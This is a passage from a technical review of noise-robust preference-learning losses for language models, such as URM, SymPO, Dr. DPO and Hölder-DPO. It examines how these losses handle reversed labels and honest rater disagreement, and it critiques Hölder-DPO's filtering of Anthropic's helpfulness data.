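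In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data and on summaries of Reddit posts, after reversing 0, 20 or 40% of the labels. Each reward model picked the best of 20 replies from a fine-tuned language model, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the language model's default reply. With Llama-3.2-3B and 40% of labels reversed, the win rate on summaries was 69.1% for the ordinary loss and 77.5% for URM. With the smaller Qwen-3-1.7B on the helpfulness data, the win rate was 58.2% for URM but only 43.9% for the ordinary loss, which means its picks did worse than the default replies. When no labels were reversed, URM's gains ranged from 0.2 to 4.2 points across the two models and two datasets. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts, which implies a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

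The gains carried over to full reinforcement learning. With 40% of the preference labels reversed, the Qwen model's win rate was 48.5% when trained against the ordinary-loss reward model and 56.5% with URM.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from ignoring confident disagreement. In the DPO experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, the new loss raised the average win rate from 71.4% with ordinary DPO to 85.9%. But rDPO reached 84.7%, even though it gives more weight than ordinary DPO to labels that contradict the model. For reward models, however, the rDPO-style correction raised the Llama average only from 75.5% to 75.7%, while URM reached 79.4%.

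### A separate flip rate for each label

Some newer methods estimate a flip rate for each pair or label instead of using one rate for all pairs. Xu and colleagues keep the flip-noise likelihood but predict the flip rate η for each pair from the lengths of the replies, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the replies' implicit rewards. A pair with a predicted rate of 50% has no effect on training, and a higher rate makes training favour the reply the rater rejected. Xu and colleagues attribute flipped labels mainly to distraction and tampering, and they assume that one Bradley-Terry model describes what all people intend.

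Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed), where one half means the label carries no information. Their method, RW-DPO, starts from an ordinary DPO fit and lowers the weight of labels that the fit strongly contradicts. It measures the contradiction in units of the median absolute deviation of all the margins, as the biweight does with ratings. Luo and colleagues added this scaling because margins grow during training, so a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels.

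RW-DPO can set a label's weight to zero and count the label as a vote for the other reply, whereas the biweight only drops a distant rating. If the label was an error, this recovers information that dropping it would lose, but if a careful rater disagreed with the majority, the method records that rater as agreeing. In tests by Luo and colleagues that reversed 10 to 30% of labels, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share of reversed labels grew.

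### Losses that are symmetric around zero

SymPO, short for Symmetric Preference Optimization, doesn't need a flip rate at all. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, require only that the loss satisfy

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K at every margin. Suppose that noise reverses each label with probability ε. A correct label has loss ℓ(z) and a reversed one has loss ℓ(−z), which equals K − ℓ(z). The expected loss is therefore

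(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + ε[K − ℓ(z)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

The term εK doesn't depend on the model, and 1 − 2ε is positive as long as ε is below one half. So the noise shrinks all differences in expected loss between reward models by the same factor, and the model that is best on noisy labels is also best on clean ones. The logistic loss doesn't satisfy the condition, because its values at +3 and −3 add up to 3.1, while twice its value at zero is 1.4.

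Differentiating both sides shows that a symmetric loss has the same slope at z and −z. A label that contradicts the model by three points therefore affects the gradient as much as one that agrees with it by three points. Under the logistic loss, the contradicting label has about twenty times the effect.

The sigmoid loss, ℓ(z) = σ(−z), is the label's residual. Its pull is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and falls to 0.045 at margins of +3 and −3. It is also close to the URM loss, which can be written as −log[1 − (1 − a)σ(−z)]. When a is near 1, the URM loss is approximately (1 − a)σ(−z), a multiple of the sigmoid loss. At the recommended a of 0.8, if the two losses are scaled to the same peak pull, their pulls differ by at most about 12% at any margin.

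In *KTO* (2024), which learns from single replies marked as desirable or undesirable, an example's influence also tends to zero as the reward the model implies for it becomes very high or very low. The paper argues that this may be a "blessing in disguise", since a desirable example with a very low implied reward may be mislabelled. It also suggests longer training and a weaker penalty β to reduce the underfitting that can result.

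The ramp loss, ℓ(z) = max(0, min(1, 1/2 − z/2)), is the closest of these losses to Tukey's biweight because it has an exact cutoff. Its pull is 0.5 between margins of −1 and +1 and zero everywhere else. In DPO-style training, every label begins inside this range because the model and its reference copy start out identical, which makes all margins zero. A label loses all influence once its margin falls below −1, where the model gives the rater's choice a probability below 27%. Unlike the biweight, the ramp also stops pulling on labels that the model agrees with by a margin above +1, and its pull drops to zero all at once. Huber's objection that the biweight's pull falls too steeply applies even more to the ramp, where moving a label's margin from −0.99 to −1.01 takes it from full influence to none.

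### Tests on digits and chat replies

Nishimori and colleagues first tested these losses on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The reward of an image was its digit, and the Bradley-Terry model generated 10,000 training labels. The researchers then reversed some of the labels at random and measured how often the trained reward model gave the larger digit the higher score:

| Loss | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
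|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

The unhinged loss, 1 − z, helps separate the effects of symmetry and redescent. It is symmetric, so the proof of noise tolerance covers it, but its gradient is the same at every margin, so it does not redescend. As noise increases, its accuracy falls more slowly than the logistic loss's, as the proof would suggest, but its accuracy on the original labels is much lower. Only the two redescending losses are accurate on the original labels and stay accurate as noise increases.

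Even the 0% column contains labels that favour the smaller digit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label for a pair such as 2 and 1 favours the 1 in 27% of cases. If all digits are equally common, about 9% of all labels favour the smaller digit before anyone reverses any. The score measures only whether the order is correct, so ignoring these labels does not lower it, even though they come from the same preference model as the rest.

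On language models the advantage was smaller. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's data or from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's replies with reference replies. The table gives win rates in percent:

| Loss | Anthropic, 0% reversed | Anthropic, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
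|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

With 40% of labels reversed, the ramp loss beat DPO by 12.5 points on digits but by only 4.0 on UltraFeedback and 0.1 on Anthropic's data. These figures average ten rounds of generating replies, and the significance tests compare those rounds, so neither shows how much the results would vary with retraining.

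The length of training probably explains part of the difference. This experiment made one pass over the training data, and on Anthropic's data DPO lost only 4.9 points as reversals rose from 0 to 40%. Wang and colleagues made three passes, and DPO with a model of the same size lost 15.6 points. The digit models were trained for 100 passes. With more passes, a model trained with the logistic loss can fit more of the wrong labels, so a redescending loss has more damage to prevent.

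The ROPO loss, from an earlier method for noisy preferences, is a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses. With the weights used here, its pull falls from a peak of 1 and levels off at about 0.25 at very negative margins. It had the highest win rate on Anthropic's original labels and was within 2.3 points of the sigmoid loss in the other three columns. These tests suggest that a loss can get much of the benefit while still giving every contradicting label some influence.

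### Rankings without sizes

Nishimori and colleagues point out that symmetric losses recover the order of the replies but not the size of the rewards. The logistic loss can recover both, because its best margin equals the log odds of the raters' choices. A symmetric loss is not proper, and its best margin depends only on which reply has more than half the labels.

The researchers prove that the correct order is enough for what they call policy improvement, where the trained language model earns a higher average true reward than its reference copy. This guarantee is modest. If three replies have true rewards of 0, 1 and 10, and training recovers 0, 9 and 10, the order is right. But with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would write the middle reply more than a third as often as the best one. With the true rewards, it would write the middle reply about once for every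 8,000 times it wrote the best one.

The proof also assumes that a reply has the higher true reward exactly when raters choose it more than half the time. A minority label therefore counts as wrong by definition, whatever the rater's reasons.

### Noise that depends on the pair

Nishimori and colleagues' second limit is that the noise must not depend on the pair. They give the example of similar replies, which raters are more likely to put in the wrong order than very different ones. In the derivation above, each pair would then have its own factor 1 − 2ε. Training would still favour the right order on every pair with an error rate below one half, but it would give less weight to pairs with higher error rates, so a model that can't fit every pair would fail on those first.

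Consistent bias is a harder case. The paper describes an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's replies to those of an older model, and argues that such one-sided noise is equivalent to random noise at the average error rate. That holds only if the errors are spread evenly over the pairs. This annotator's errors all fall on the pairs where GPT-4's reply is worse. On those pairs, ε is 1 and the factor is −1, so training learns the bias. The formal result excludes this case by requiring error rates below one half.

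Wang and colleagues argue that the URM loss can handle noise that varies between pairs, as long as the assumed noise rate η is no lower than the highest rate for any pair. To test this, they set each pair's flip rate using an ordinary reward model's scores, so that labels were flipped more often when the two scores were similar. With an average flip rate of 40%, the win rate was 46.0% with the ordinary loss and 54.6% with URM. The argument again assumes that every pair has one right answer, with no uncertainty about which it is.

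### Reversed labels and dissenting raters

All the reversals in these experiments are artificial, including those that vary between pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which introduces another method for down-weighting suspect pairs, comes closest to imitating a difference in taste. It tests both random reversals and reversals that depend on the length of the replies and create a bias towards shorter ones. The method does better than other noise-robust methods under both. But a group of raters who like short answers could produce very similar labels, and the experiment would count their preference as noise.

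The experiments therefore measure resistance to error, not how a loss treats dissent. The gains on unaltered data don't show this either, because the AI judge that decides each comparison may favor the same responses as the majority. Telling discarded mistakes from discarded dissent requires examining the real labels that a loss removes, as the developers of Hölder-DPO, another redescending loss, did with Anthropic's data.

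## Hölder-DPO and the labels it removed from Anthropic's data

Hölder-DPO is a version of DPO with a built-in method for finding wrong labels. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) applied it to Anthropic's data without reversing any labels first. They estimated that about a quarter of the labels were wrong, and removed them. They printed the full conversations for two of the removed labels, so readers can judge whether those labels were mistakes.

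### How far a reversed label can move the model

Fujisawa and colleagues treat a preference dataset as a mixture. A share 1 − ε of the pairs comes from a clean distribution, and a share ε from a distribution of reversed pairs, in which the recorded winner is the worse reply. They aim to train on the mixture and still get the model that the clean data alone would produce.

They use the influence function to measure how far a method falls short of this. Training on clean data stops at parameters where the average gradient is zero. A small share ε of reversed pairs makes that average nonzero, so the parameters shift until it is zero again. To first order, the shift is ε times the average gradient of the reversed pairs, divided by the curvature of the loss on the clean data. The curvature doesn't depend on the reversed pairs, so their influence depends only on their gradient.

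By their definition, a method redescends if this influence tends to zero as the model's reward for the reply the label rejects goes to infinity. The label's margin then goes to minus infinity. The influence never has to reach zero at any finite margin, so this is what Koller and Mächler call weakly redescending. The paper reaches the following results for DPO and four variants, where c is the flip rate that the developer assumes:

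| Method | Change from DPO | Weight of a reversed label as its margin falls |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | rises to 1 |
| cDPO | mixes in the opposite label | rises to 1 − c |
| rDPO | corrects the average loss for flips | rises to (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) |
| IPO | squared error between the margin and a fixed target | grows without limit |
| Dr. DPO | reweights pairs by their probability | stays at 1 on average |

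A contradicting label affects IPO the way an extreme rating affects the mean. The other results also mean that a reversed label keeps its influence however implausible it becomes, and Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that none of the five methods redescends. They are right about the first four, but their proof for Dr. DPO contains a mistake.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents Dr. DPO, which is designed to reduce the effect of wrongly ordered pairs. Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's DPO pull by p^(1/β′), where p is again the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice, and divides it by the average of p^(1/β′) over the dataset. The constant β′ controls how sharply the weight falls as p decreases. The paper gives an example of two pairs with log p equal to −0.1 and −1.0, where the second pair's label is reversed. With β′ = 0.1, the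 weights are about 2 and 0.

The proof by Fujisawa and colleagues averages over the reversed pairs only. In the example, the second pair is the only reversed one, so its value would be divided by itself, giving it a weight of 1. When the average covers the whole dataset, the clean pairs keep it well above zero while p^(1/β′) goes to zero for the reversed pair. The reversed pair's weight then goes to zero too, so Dr. DPO meets the definition.

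### The loss and its extra factor

For a label with probability p, the Hölder-DPO loss is

L = −(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ),

where γ is a positive constant that Fujisawa and colleagues set to 2 by default. The loss is 0 when p is 0 and −1 when p is 1, so a single label can never cost more than one unit. The logistic loss of a label has no such limit.

The formula comes from the density-power divergence, a measure from robust statistics of how far a model is from the data. DPO's logistic loss corresponds to the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence. The second term of the exact density-power divergence adds up powers of the model's probabilities over all possible outcomes. For one pair with two possible labels, this sum would be p^(1+γ) + (1 − p)^(1+γ). Fujisawa and colleagues instead sum over all possible prompts and replies. Nobody can compute this sum, so they replace it with an average over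 the recorded labels. They acknowledge that the approximation is coarse, and it also changes what the loss learns on split pairs.

In their theory, the influence of a reversed label is its DPO gradient multiplied by p^γ. At a margin of −3, p is 0.047, so with γ = 2 the label keeps about 0.2% of its DPO pull. Differentiating the loss in their published code, *HolderDPO* (2025), gives a slightly different result:

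pull = γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)².

The DPO pull supplies one factor of 1 − p. The second appears because the code computes both terms of the loss from the recorded labels, whereas in the theory the second term does not depend on them. For labels that strongly contradict the model, 1 − p is close to 1, so the difference is small. For labels that the model agrees with, the code's pull is much smaller than the theory's. The code's pull peaks at p = γ/(γ + 2), which is 50% for γ = 2 and 80% for γ = 8.

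The next table gives a label's pull as a percentage of its pull at a margin of zero. The flip-noise column uses the 5% flip rate implied by the reward models that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017.

| Margin | DPO | Flip-noise likelihood (η = 5%) | Dr. DPO (β′ = 1) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 9 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| −1 | 146 | 135 | 79 | 62 |
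| −3 | 191 | 97 | 18 | 3 |
| −5 | 199 | 24 | 3 | 0.07 |

The Hölder-DPO column is the same at +3 and −3 because the loss is symmetric when γ is 2. The values of 2p³ − 3p² at opposite margins always add up to −1, as Nishimori and colleagues require. This symmetry probably explains the method's resistance to heavy noise better than the influence function does. An influence function covers only a tiny share of bad labels, so it can't guarantee much when 40% are wrong. The argument for symmetric losses covers any uniform rate of random reversals below one half. For other values of γ the loss isn't symmetric, so that argument doesn't apply.

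### Earlier losses with the same property

The paper's abstract calls Hölder-DPO the first principled alignment loss with a provable redescending property and says that no existing alignment method has this property. The second claim is too broad. The definition requires only that a loss's pull tend to zero, and the pull of the flip-noise likelihood that Christiano and colleagues used does so, though slowly.

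The loss that Christiano and colleagues used depends only on the margin, so it can also be used for language models, although they trained reward models for games and simulated robots. Xu and colleagues use the same likelihood in a version of DPO. Dr. DPO, one of the methods that Fujisawa and colleagues tested, is also a counterexample. At its usual setting of β′ = 1, minimising its loss over the whole dataset is the same as maximising the average of p, so it has the same solution as the sigmoid loss.

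Fujisawa and colleagues may well have been the first to make redescending an explicit requirement for training language models on preferences, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Christiano and colleagues didn't discuss outliers, and Wu and colleagues derived Dr. DPO from a different theory. The Hölder-DPO loss also fades much faster than the flip-noise likelihood, and Fujisawa and colleagues added a procedure for estimating how many labels are wrong and which ones.

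### Estimating how many labels are wrong

If the loss ignores reversed labels, the model is in effect fitting only the clean part of the data, which has a total weight of 1 − ε instead of 1. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probabilities by a scale factor ξ and choose the value that fits best, which should be close to 1 − ε. The solution needs no further training:

ξ = (average of p) × Σp^γ / Σp^(1+γ), and the estimated share of wrong labels is 1 − ξ.

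The Hölder-DPO estimate of the share of wrong labels includes the average of p as a correction. Because p is at most 1, the ratio of the two sums is at least 1, so without the correction the estimate could never exceed zero.

The formula gives the right answer in the ideal case that the paper considers, where the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every wrong label a probability of 0. Other cases are easy to work out with γ = 2:

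| What the model predicts | Labels that are really wrong | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% for correct labels, 0% for wrong ones | any share | the true share |
| 50% for every label | any share | 0% |
| 95% for half of the labels, 60% for the rest | none | 9% |
| Certainty for the majority's choice, when every pair splits 80 to 20 | none | 20% |

In the third case, the model's predictions match every rater's label, with higher probabilities on some pairs than on others, and the formula still estimates that 9% of the labels are wrong. In the last case, all raters report their real preferences and the estimate equals the minority's share. The formula measures how much the model's probabilities vary from label to label. Wrong labels, close calls and differences of opinion all increase that variation.

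The last step sorts the labels by p and flags the lowest ones until their number matches the estimate. The paper calls p the likelihood that a label belongs to the clean data. But p increases with the margin, so this step ranks labels by margin, as Wang and colleagues did in 2024 using the average margins of ten reward models. Removing the flagged labels imposes an exact cutoff, as the biweight does, whereas the training loss only shrinks a label's influence toward zero.

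### Tests with planted errors

The most controlled test used IMDb film reviews. Fujisawa and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of each review, had a fine-tuned GPT-2 write four continuations, and scored them with SiEBERT, a model that detects positive sentiment. They dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, trained on 10,000 of the rest, and reversed between 10 and 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every noise level, and its reward fell only slightly as noise increased. Because SiEBERT alone determined the original labels and near ties had been removed, each reversed label was certainly an error.

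At 40% reversed, they also varied γ. Precision is the share of flagged labels that they had really reversed. The last two columns are calculated from the others, for 10,000 training pairs:

| γ | Average reward | Estimated share wrong | Precision | Correct labels flagged | Reversed labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 890 | 2,390 |
| 2 | 0.942 | 23.7% | 92.9% | 170 | 1,800 |
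| 4 | 0.945 | 30.8% | 89.0% | 340 | 1,260 |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41.2% | 83.3% | 690 | 570 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 43.8% | 78.6% | 940 | 560 |

The default γ of 2 flags few correct labels but misses 45% of the reversed ones. Raising γ to 6 catches most of the reversed labels but flags about four times as many correct ones. Going from 6 to 8 flags another 250 correct labels and catches only about ten more errors. Fujisawa and colleagues note that the best γ depends on the true share of wrong labels, which a developer usually doesn't know. With γ at 2, the estimate of that share was accurate until 20% of the labels were reversed, then began to level off.

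Detection was almost perfect on Golden HH, a curated version of Anthropic's data with 42,500 training examples, in which replies written by GPT-4 replace poor ones. The researchers trained two small models on it, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, and compared their replies with GPT-4's. Only Phi-2 trained with Hölder-DPO won more than half of the comparisons. The dataset probably made detection easier. If the preferred replies come from GPT-4 and the others don't, a model can spot a reversed label by recognising GPT-4's style. That clue is missing when raters choose between two replies by the same assistant.

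They also tested larger models on OASST1, a collection of 18,000 messages in 35 languages, after reversing 40% of the labels. The table gives win rates in percent:

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| rDPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

Dr. DPO, which the paper classifies as not redescending, achieved 39 to 50% of Hölder-DPO's gain over DPO. rDPO, which does not redescend, did slightly worse than DPO. One would expect these results if fading influence helps against randomly reversed labels and Dr. DPO's influence also fades.

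### A quarter of Anthropic's labels

Fujisawa and colleagues then trained Phi-2 on Anthropic's data without artificially reversing any labels. The method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, the highest share among the three datasets they examined. Wu and colleagues count about 170,000 dialogues in the data, so a quarter would be more than 40,000 labels.

Fujisawa and colleagues point out that earlier work also found substantial noise in these data. Two of the earlier estimates, from the ten reward models and from the relabelling by Yeh and colleagues, were also 25%. The match with the reward models is weak support, because both methods count labels that are implausible under a trained model. The relabelling is independent evidence, but the sample was small, and the matching figure doesn't show whether relabelling and Hölder-DPO pick out the same labels.

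The 25% estimate could also be too low or too high. On the film reviews, the same γ gave an estimate of 24% when the true share was 40%. But close calls and honest disagreement raise the estimate, as the calculations above show, and the relabellers' notes showed that Anthropic's data contain plenty of both.

The removed labels themselves are therefore more informative. Fujisawa and colleagues inspected some of them and report a consistent pattern in which many of the prompts are harmful or unethical requests that an assistant should refuse, but both replies provide information. The rankings of such pairs are inconsistent. They don't say how many of the removed pairs fit this description, but they include two examples in their appendix.

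### Two removed labels

In the first example, a user repeatedly asks how to take an illegal drug. Neither reply refuses. The reply labelled as better reassures the user and starts to offer a suggestion but gives no details. The rejected reply offers to show pictures or a video. In the second example, a user wants to spy on someone without being noticed. The favoured reply is vague and mentions the risk of discovery, while the rejected one suggests specific ways to hide the equipment.

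Fujisawa and colleagues interpret both labels as reversed. In each case, they say, the rater marked the rejected reply as worse because it was slightly more informative. They argue that the more informative reply should have won on helpfulness.

That argument depends on judging the replies by helpfulness. If they are judged by harm instead, the less informative reply is better and both labels are correct. Anthropic's raters judged replies by harm whenever they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and both prompts look like such attempts. A careful rater would then have marked the more specific reply as more harmful, producing the labels that the method removed.

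Fujisawa and colleagues say that an assistant should politely decline such requests, and that standard also supports the labels. A vague answer is closer to declining than a specific one, so a rater who agreed with them would have had a good reason to prefer the vague answer.

The pairs may still be poor training data. Wu and colleagues distinguish pointwise noise (low-quality replies) from pairwise noise (replies in the wrong order). Both examples have pointwise noise, since all four replies are bad answers, but the order within each pair is defensible. The best remedy for such a pair is to add a reply that declines the request. Deleting the pair loses the information that the more specific answer is worse, and reversing the label would teach the model to prefer it.

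The model may have given these labels a low probability because a single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the more informative reply wins in most of the dataset, a model trained on all of it will predict that reply to win here too. Labels based on harmlessness then look like outliers, even if every rater who judged harmlessness would agree with them. Two examples can't show how often this happened among the more than 40,000 removed labels, but Fujisawa and colleagues chose them to illustrate mislabelling, and neither is a clear mistake.

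### What the win rates can detect

The main evidence that the removed labels were bad is that models trained without them did better. Fujisawa and colleagues trained models on both the original and the cleaned data, and every method they compared had a higher win rate when trained on the cleaned data. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data also beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. They conclude that Hölder-DPO can be used to filter data before ordinary training.

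The judge compared each trained model's reply with the reply marked as preferred in the dataset and chose the better one. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but its list of models identifies it as GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest member of a later family. This comparison can show whether the trained model's replies are better on average by the judge's standards, but not whether the removed labels were wrong, because removing them could raise the win rate for several reasons. Some may have been errors. Others may have ranked two bad replies correctly without teaching the model anything useful. Others may have expressed preferences that differ from the judge's standards, and removing those would raise the win rate because the model learned less about them.

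An average over all prompts can also hide damage on a few. If 5% of the test prompts are harmful requests and the win rate on them falls by 20 points after cleaning, that lowers the overall win rate by only one point. A gain of slightly more than one point on the remaining prompts would offset that. Given the two examples, the first prompts to check would be requests that the assistant should refuse.

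Results from Wu and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained Pythia-2.8B with Dr. DPO on Anthropic's data and used GPT-4 to compare its replies with the dataset's preferred ones. The model's win rate rose from 56.7% with the original labels to 61.7% when they reversed 40% of them, but its agreement with the raters on test pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%. Reversed labels should not make a model better, so a higher win rate is weak evidence that the labels have improved.

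A more direct test of the reversal hypothesis would be to flip the removed labels instead of deleting them. This should help more than deletion if most of them were reversed, because the model would gain many correct labels. It should help less, or do damage, if most were close calls, bad pairs or judgements about harmlessness. It would be more informative still to show a random sample of the removed pairs to several new raters, with the original question and an option to say that both replies are bad.

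### Majority opinion as the true target

In the appendix's broader impacts statement, Fujisawa and colleagues write that they treat the majority opinion in the training data as the true target and minority opinions as "noise to be filtered out". They consider this reasonable for removing toxic content or following instructions, where they expect most people to share an implicit standard. But they call disregarding minority voices "inappropriate and potentially harmful" where people are forming opinions or deliberating, and recommend training methods that protect underrepresented groups. They add that no rule for combining preferences can satisfy every reasonable requirement, so the choice of rule has to depend on the task.

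This restriction is sensible but hard to apply to a dataset like Anthropic's, which mixes instructions to follow, harmful requests and questions of taste. To apply it, a developer would have to separate these before running the filter, and Fujisawa and colleagues ran the filter on the whole dataset.

The two removed labels also concern harmful requests, which are close to the toxic content for which the method is suitable, according to the statement. Most people may well agree that a vague answer to such a request is less bad than a detailed one. But the method has no information about what most people think of a particular pair. It relies on the majority of labels across the dataset, as one model generalises from them. A standard that nearly everyone shares can still be in the minority there if most labels were given in answer to a different question.

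## What each loss learns when raters split 70 to 30

Anthropic's data mix wrong labels with honest disagreement, so it is hard to see what a loss does to disagreement alone. To isolate disagreement, suppose an unlimited number of raters compare replies A and B, every rater reports a real preference, and 70% choose A. Suppose also that the reward model can assign any scores to the two replies. Each loss then leads the model to predict some probability that a rater prefers A, and an accurate model would predict 70%. The predictions in this section are original calculations from the loss formulas, not published results.

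### Where the pulls balance

Let d be the score of A minus the score of B, and let p = σ(d) be the predicted probability of A. The model gives probability p to every label for A and 1 − p to every label for B. If pull(p) stands for the pull of a label with probability p, the two groups of labels balance when

0.7 × pull(p) = 0.3 × pull(1 − p).

Under the logistic loss the pull is 1 − p, so the condition becomes 0.7(1 − p) = 0.3p, which gives p = 0.7. The score gap d is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

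The flip-noise likelihood attributes some of the dissent to chance reversals. It matches η + (1 − 2η)p to the observed share of 70%, which gives

p = (0.7 − η) / (1 − 2η).

If the flip rate η is 5%, the rate implied by the reward models of Christiano and colleagues, the prediction is 72%. If η is 20%, it is 83%. A developer who knows η can still recover the raters' split from these predictions. At η = 20%, for example, 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.7. From η = 30% upwards, chance reversals can account for all of the dissent, so the prediction is 100% and the developer can no longer recover the split from it. The setting that Wang and colleagues recommend for their URM loss corresponds to a flip rate of 44%, so the prediction is 100% for any majority above 56%.

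A symmetric loss treats the 30% of labels for B exactly like a 30% share of reversed labels, so its expected value is

0.4ℓ(d) + 0.3K.

Only ℓ(d) depends on the model. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as d grows, so the best score gap is infinite and the best prediction is 100%. A 51 to 49 split would replace the factor 0.4 with 0.02, which slows training but doesn't change the optimum.

The ramp loss is a partial exception because it is flat beyond a margin of 1. All score gaps of 1 or more are equally good, so a model that starts with equal scores stops near 1, where it predicts 73%. This is close to 70% only by coincidence, since the model would stop at the same gap for a 51 to 49 pair or a 99 to 1 pair.

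Real training also ends before the score gap becomes infinite. If training with the sigmoid loss stops when the prediction for a 70 to 30 pair reaches 95%, the prediction for a unanimous pair will have reached 98% and that for a 51 to 49 pair 58%. The predictions therefore still partly reflect how the raters split, but they also depend on how long training lasted.

| Loss | Redescends | Proper | Predicted probability of A | Score gap |
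|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | no | yes | 70% | 0.85 |
| cDPO, η = 20% | no | no | 62% | 0.49 |
| rDPO, η = 20% | no | no | 83% | 1.61 |
| Flip-noise likelihood, η = 5% | yes | no | 72% | 0.96 |
| Flip-noise likelihood, η = 20% | yes | no | 83% | 1.61 |
| URM, recommended setting | yes | no | 100% | unbounded |
| Sigmoid, or Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 | yes | no | 100% | unbounded |
| Ramp | yes | no | 73% or more | 1 or more |
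| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 (squared error on the probability) | yes | yes | 70% | 0.85 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 (default) | yes | no | 100% | unbounded |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 4 | yes | no | 100% or 0%, depending on the start | unbounded |
| Biweight, cutoff 0.9 | yes | no | 100% or 0%, depending on the start | unbounded |

### Hölder-DPO with and without its approximation

The pull of the Hölder-DPO loss, as its published code computes it, is γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)². Putting this into the balance condition gives, for γ below 2,

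log[p/(1 − p)] = log(0.7/0.3) / (2 − γ).

The loss multiplies the log odds of the raters' choices by 1/(2 − γ). At γ = 1 the factor is 1, so the prediction is 70%. The loss is then −2p + p², which equals (1 − p)² − 1, the squared error on the probability (the Brier score) minus a constant. At γ = 1.5 the log odds double and the prediction is 84%. At γ = 2, the default in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, the loss is symmetric and the prediction is 100%.

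Fujisawa and colleagues tried different values of γ on film reviews. Only γ = 1 would preserve a split between raters, and it produced the lowest reward. But every label that went against the majority in that test was a deliberately added error, so preserving splits could not have helped.

The approximation in the loss causes the distortion. When statisticians apply the density-power divergence to logistic regression, as in *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016), they compare probabilities over both possible outcomes. For a label with probability p, the exact loss is

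−(1 + γ)p^γ + γ[p^(1+γ) + (1 − p)^(1+γ)].

Averaging over the 70% and the 30%, and differentiating with respect to the predicted probability of A, gives

γ(1 + γ)(p − 0.7)[p^(γ−1) + (1 − p)^(γ−1)].

The last bracket is always positive, so for any γ the expected loss falls until p reaches 70% and then rises. The term (1 − p)^(1+γ) holds the prediction at 70%, but the published code leaves it out.

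Without the approximation, the loss at γ = 2, the default in Hölder-DPO, simplifies to 3(1 − p)² − 1, which is again the Brier score, or squared error on the probability. This loss would still redescend. *Robust and Adaptive Functional Logistic Regression* (2023), which uses the exact divergence, describes the influence function of such estimators as bounded and redescending for large outliers. But the influence would fade more slowly. At a margin of −3, a label would have 34% of the influence it has at a margin of zero, compared with 3% under the published code. Resistance to planted errors would probably be weaker.

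The theory behind Hölder-DPO doesn't cover split pairs well either. It assumes that p^γ is close to zero for a reversed label once the model is correct. On a pair split 70 to 30 in favour of A, a correct model gives a reversed label, which favours B, a probability p of 30%. With γ = 2, p^γ is 0.09 for that label, compared with 0.49 for a label that favours A.

### When the starting point decides

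For γ above 2, training moves the prediction away from the balance point. A prediction that starts above this point goes to 100%, and one that starts below it goes to 0%, which is the minority's verdict. For the 70 to 30 pair, the balance point is 40% when γ is 4, 45% when γ is 6, and 46% when γ is 8.

At γ = 4, the expected loss is −0.7 if the model is certain of A and −0.3 if it is certain of B, so the majority's choice fits better. Gradient descent may miss the better fit because it moves downhill from its starting point, as iterative reweighting did with the ten ratings. DPO training starts at 50%, so an isolated pair would end with the majority's choice. But in a real dataset, labels on other pairs also move the scores of A and B. If those labels lower the predicted probability of A to 45% when γ is 8, the 70% of raters who prefer A aren't enough to raise it again.

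The biweight with a cutoff of 0.9 behaves in the same way, and the steps are easy to follow. Suppose an ordinary logistic fit has reached 70%. Labels for A have a residual of 0.3 and keep 79% of their weight, while labels for B have a residual of 0.7 and keep 16%. The weighted share of A is

0.7 × 0.79 / (0.7 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.16) = 0.92.

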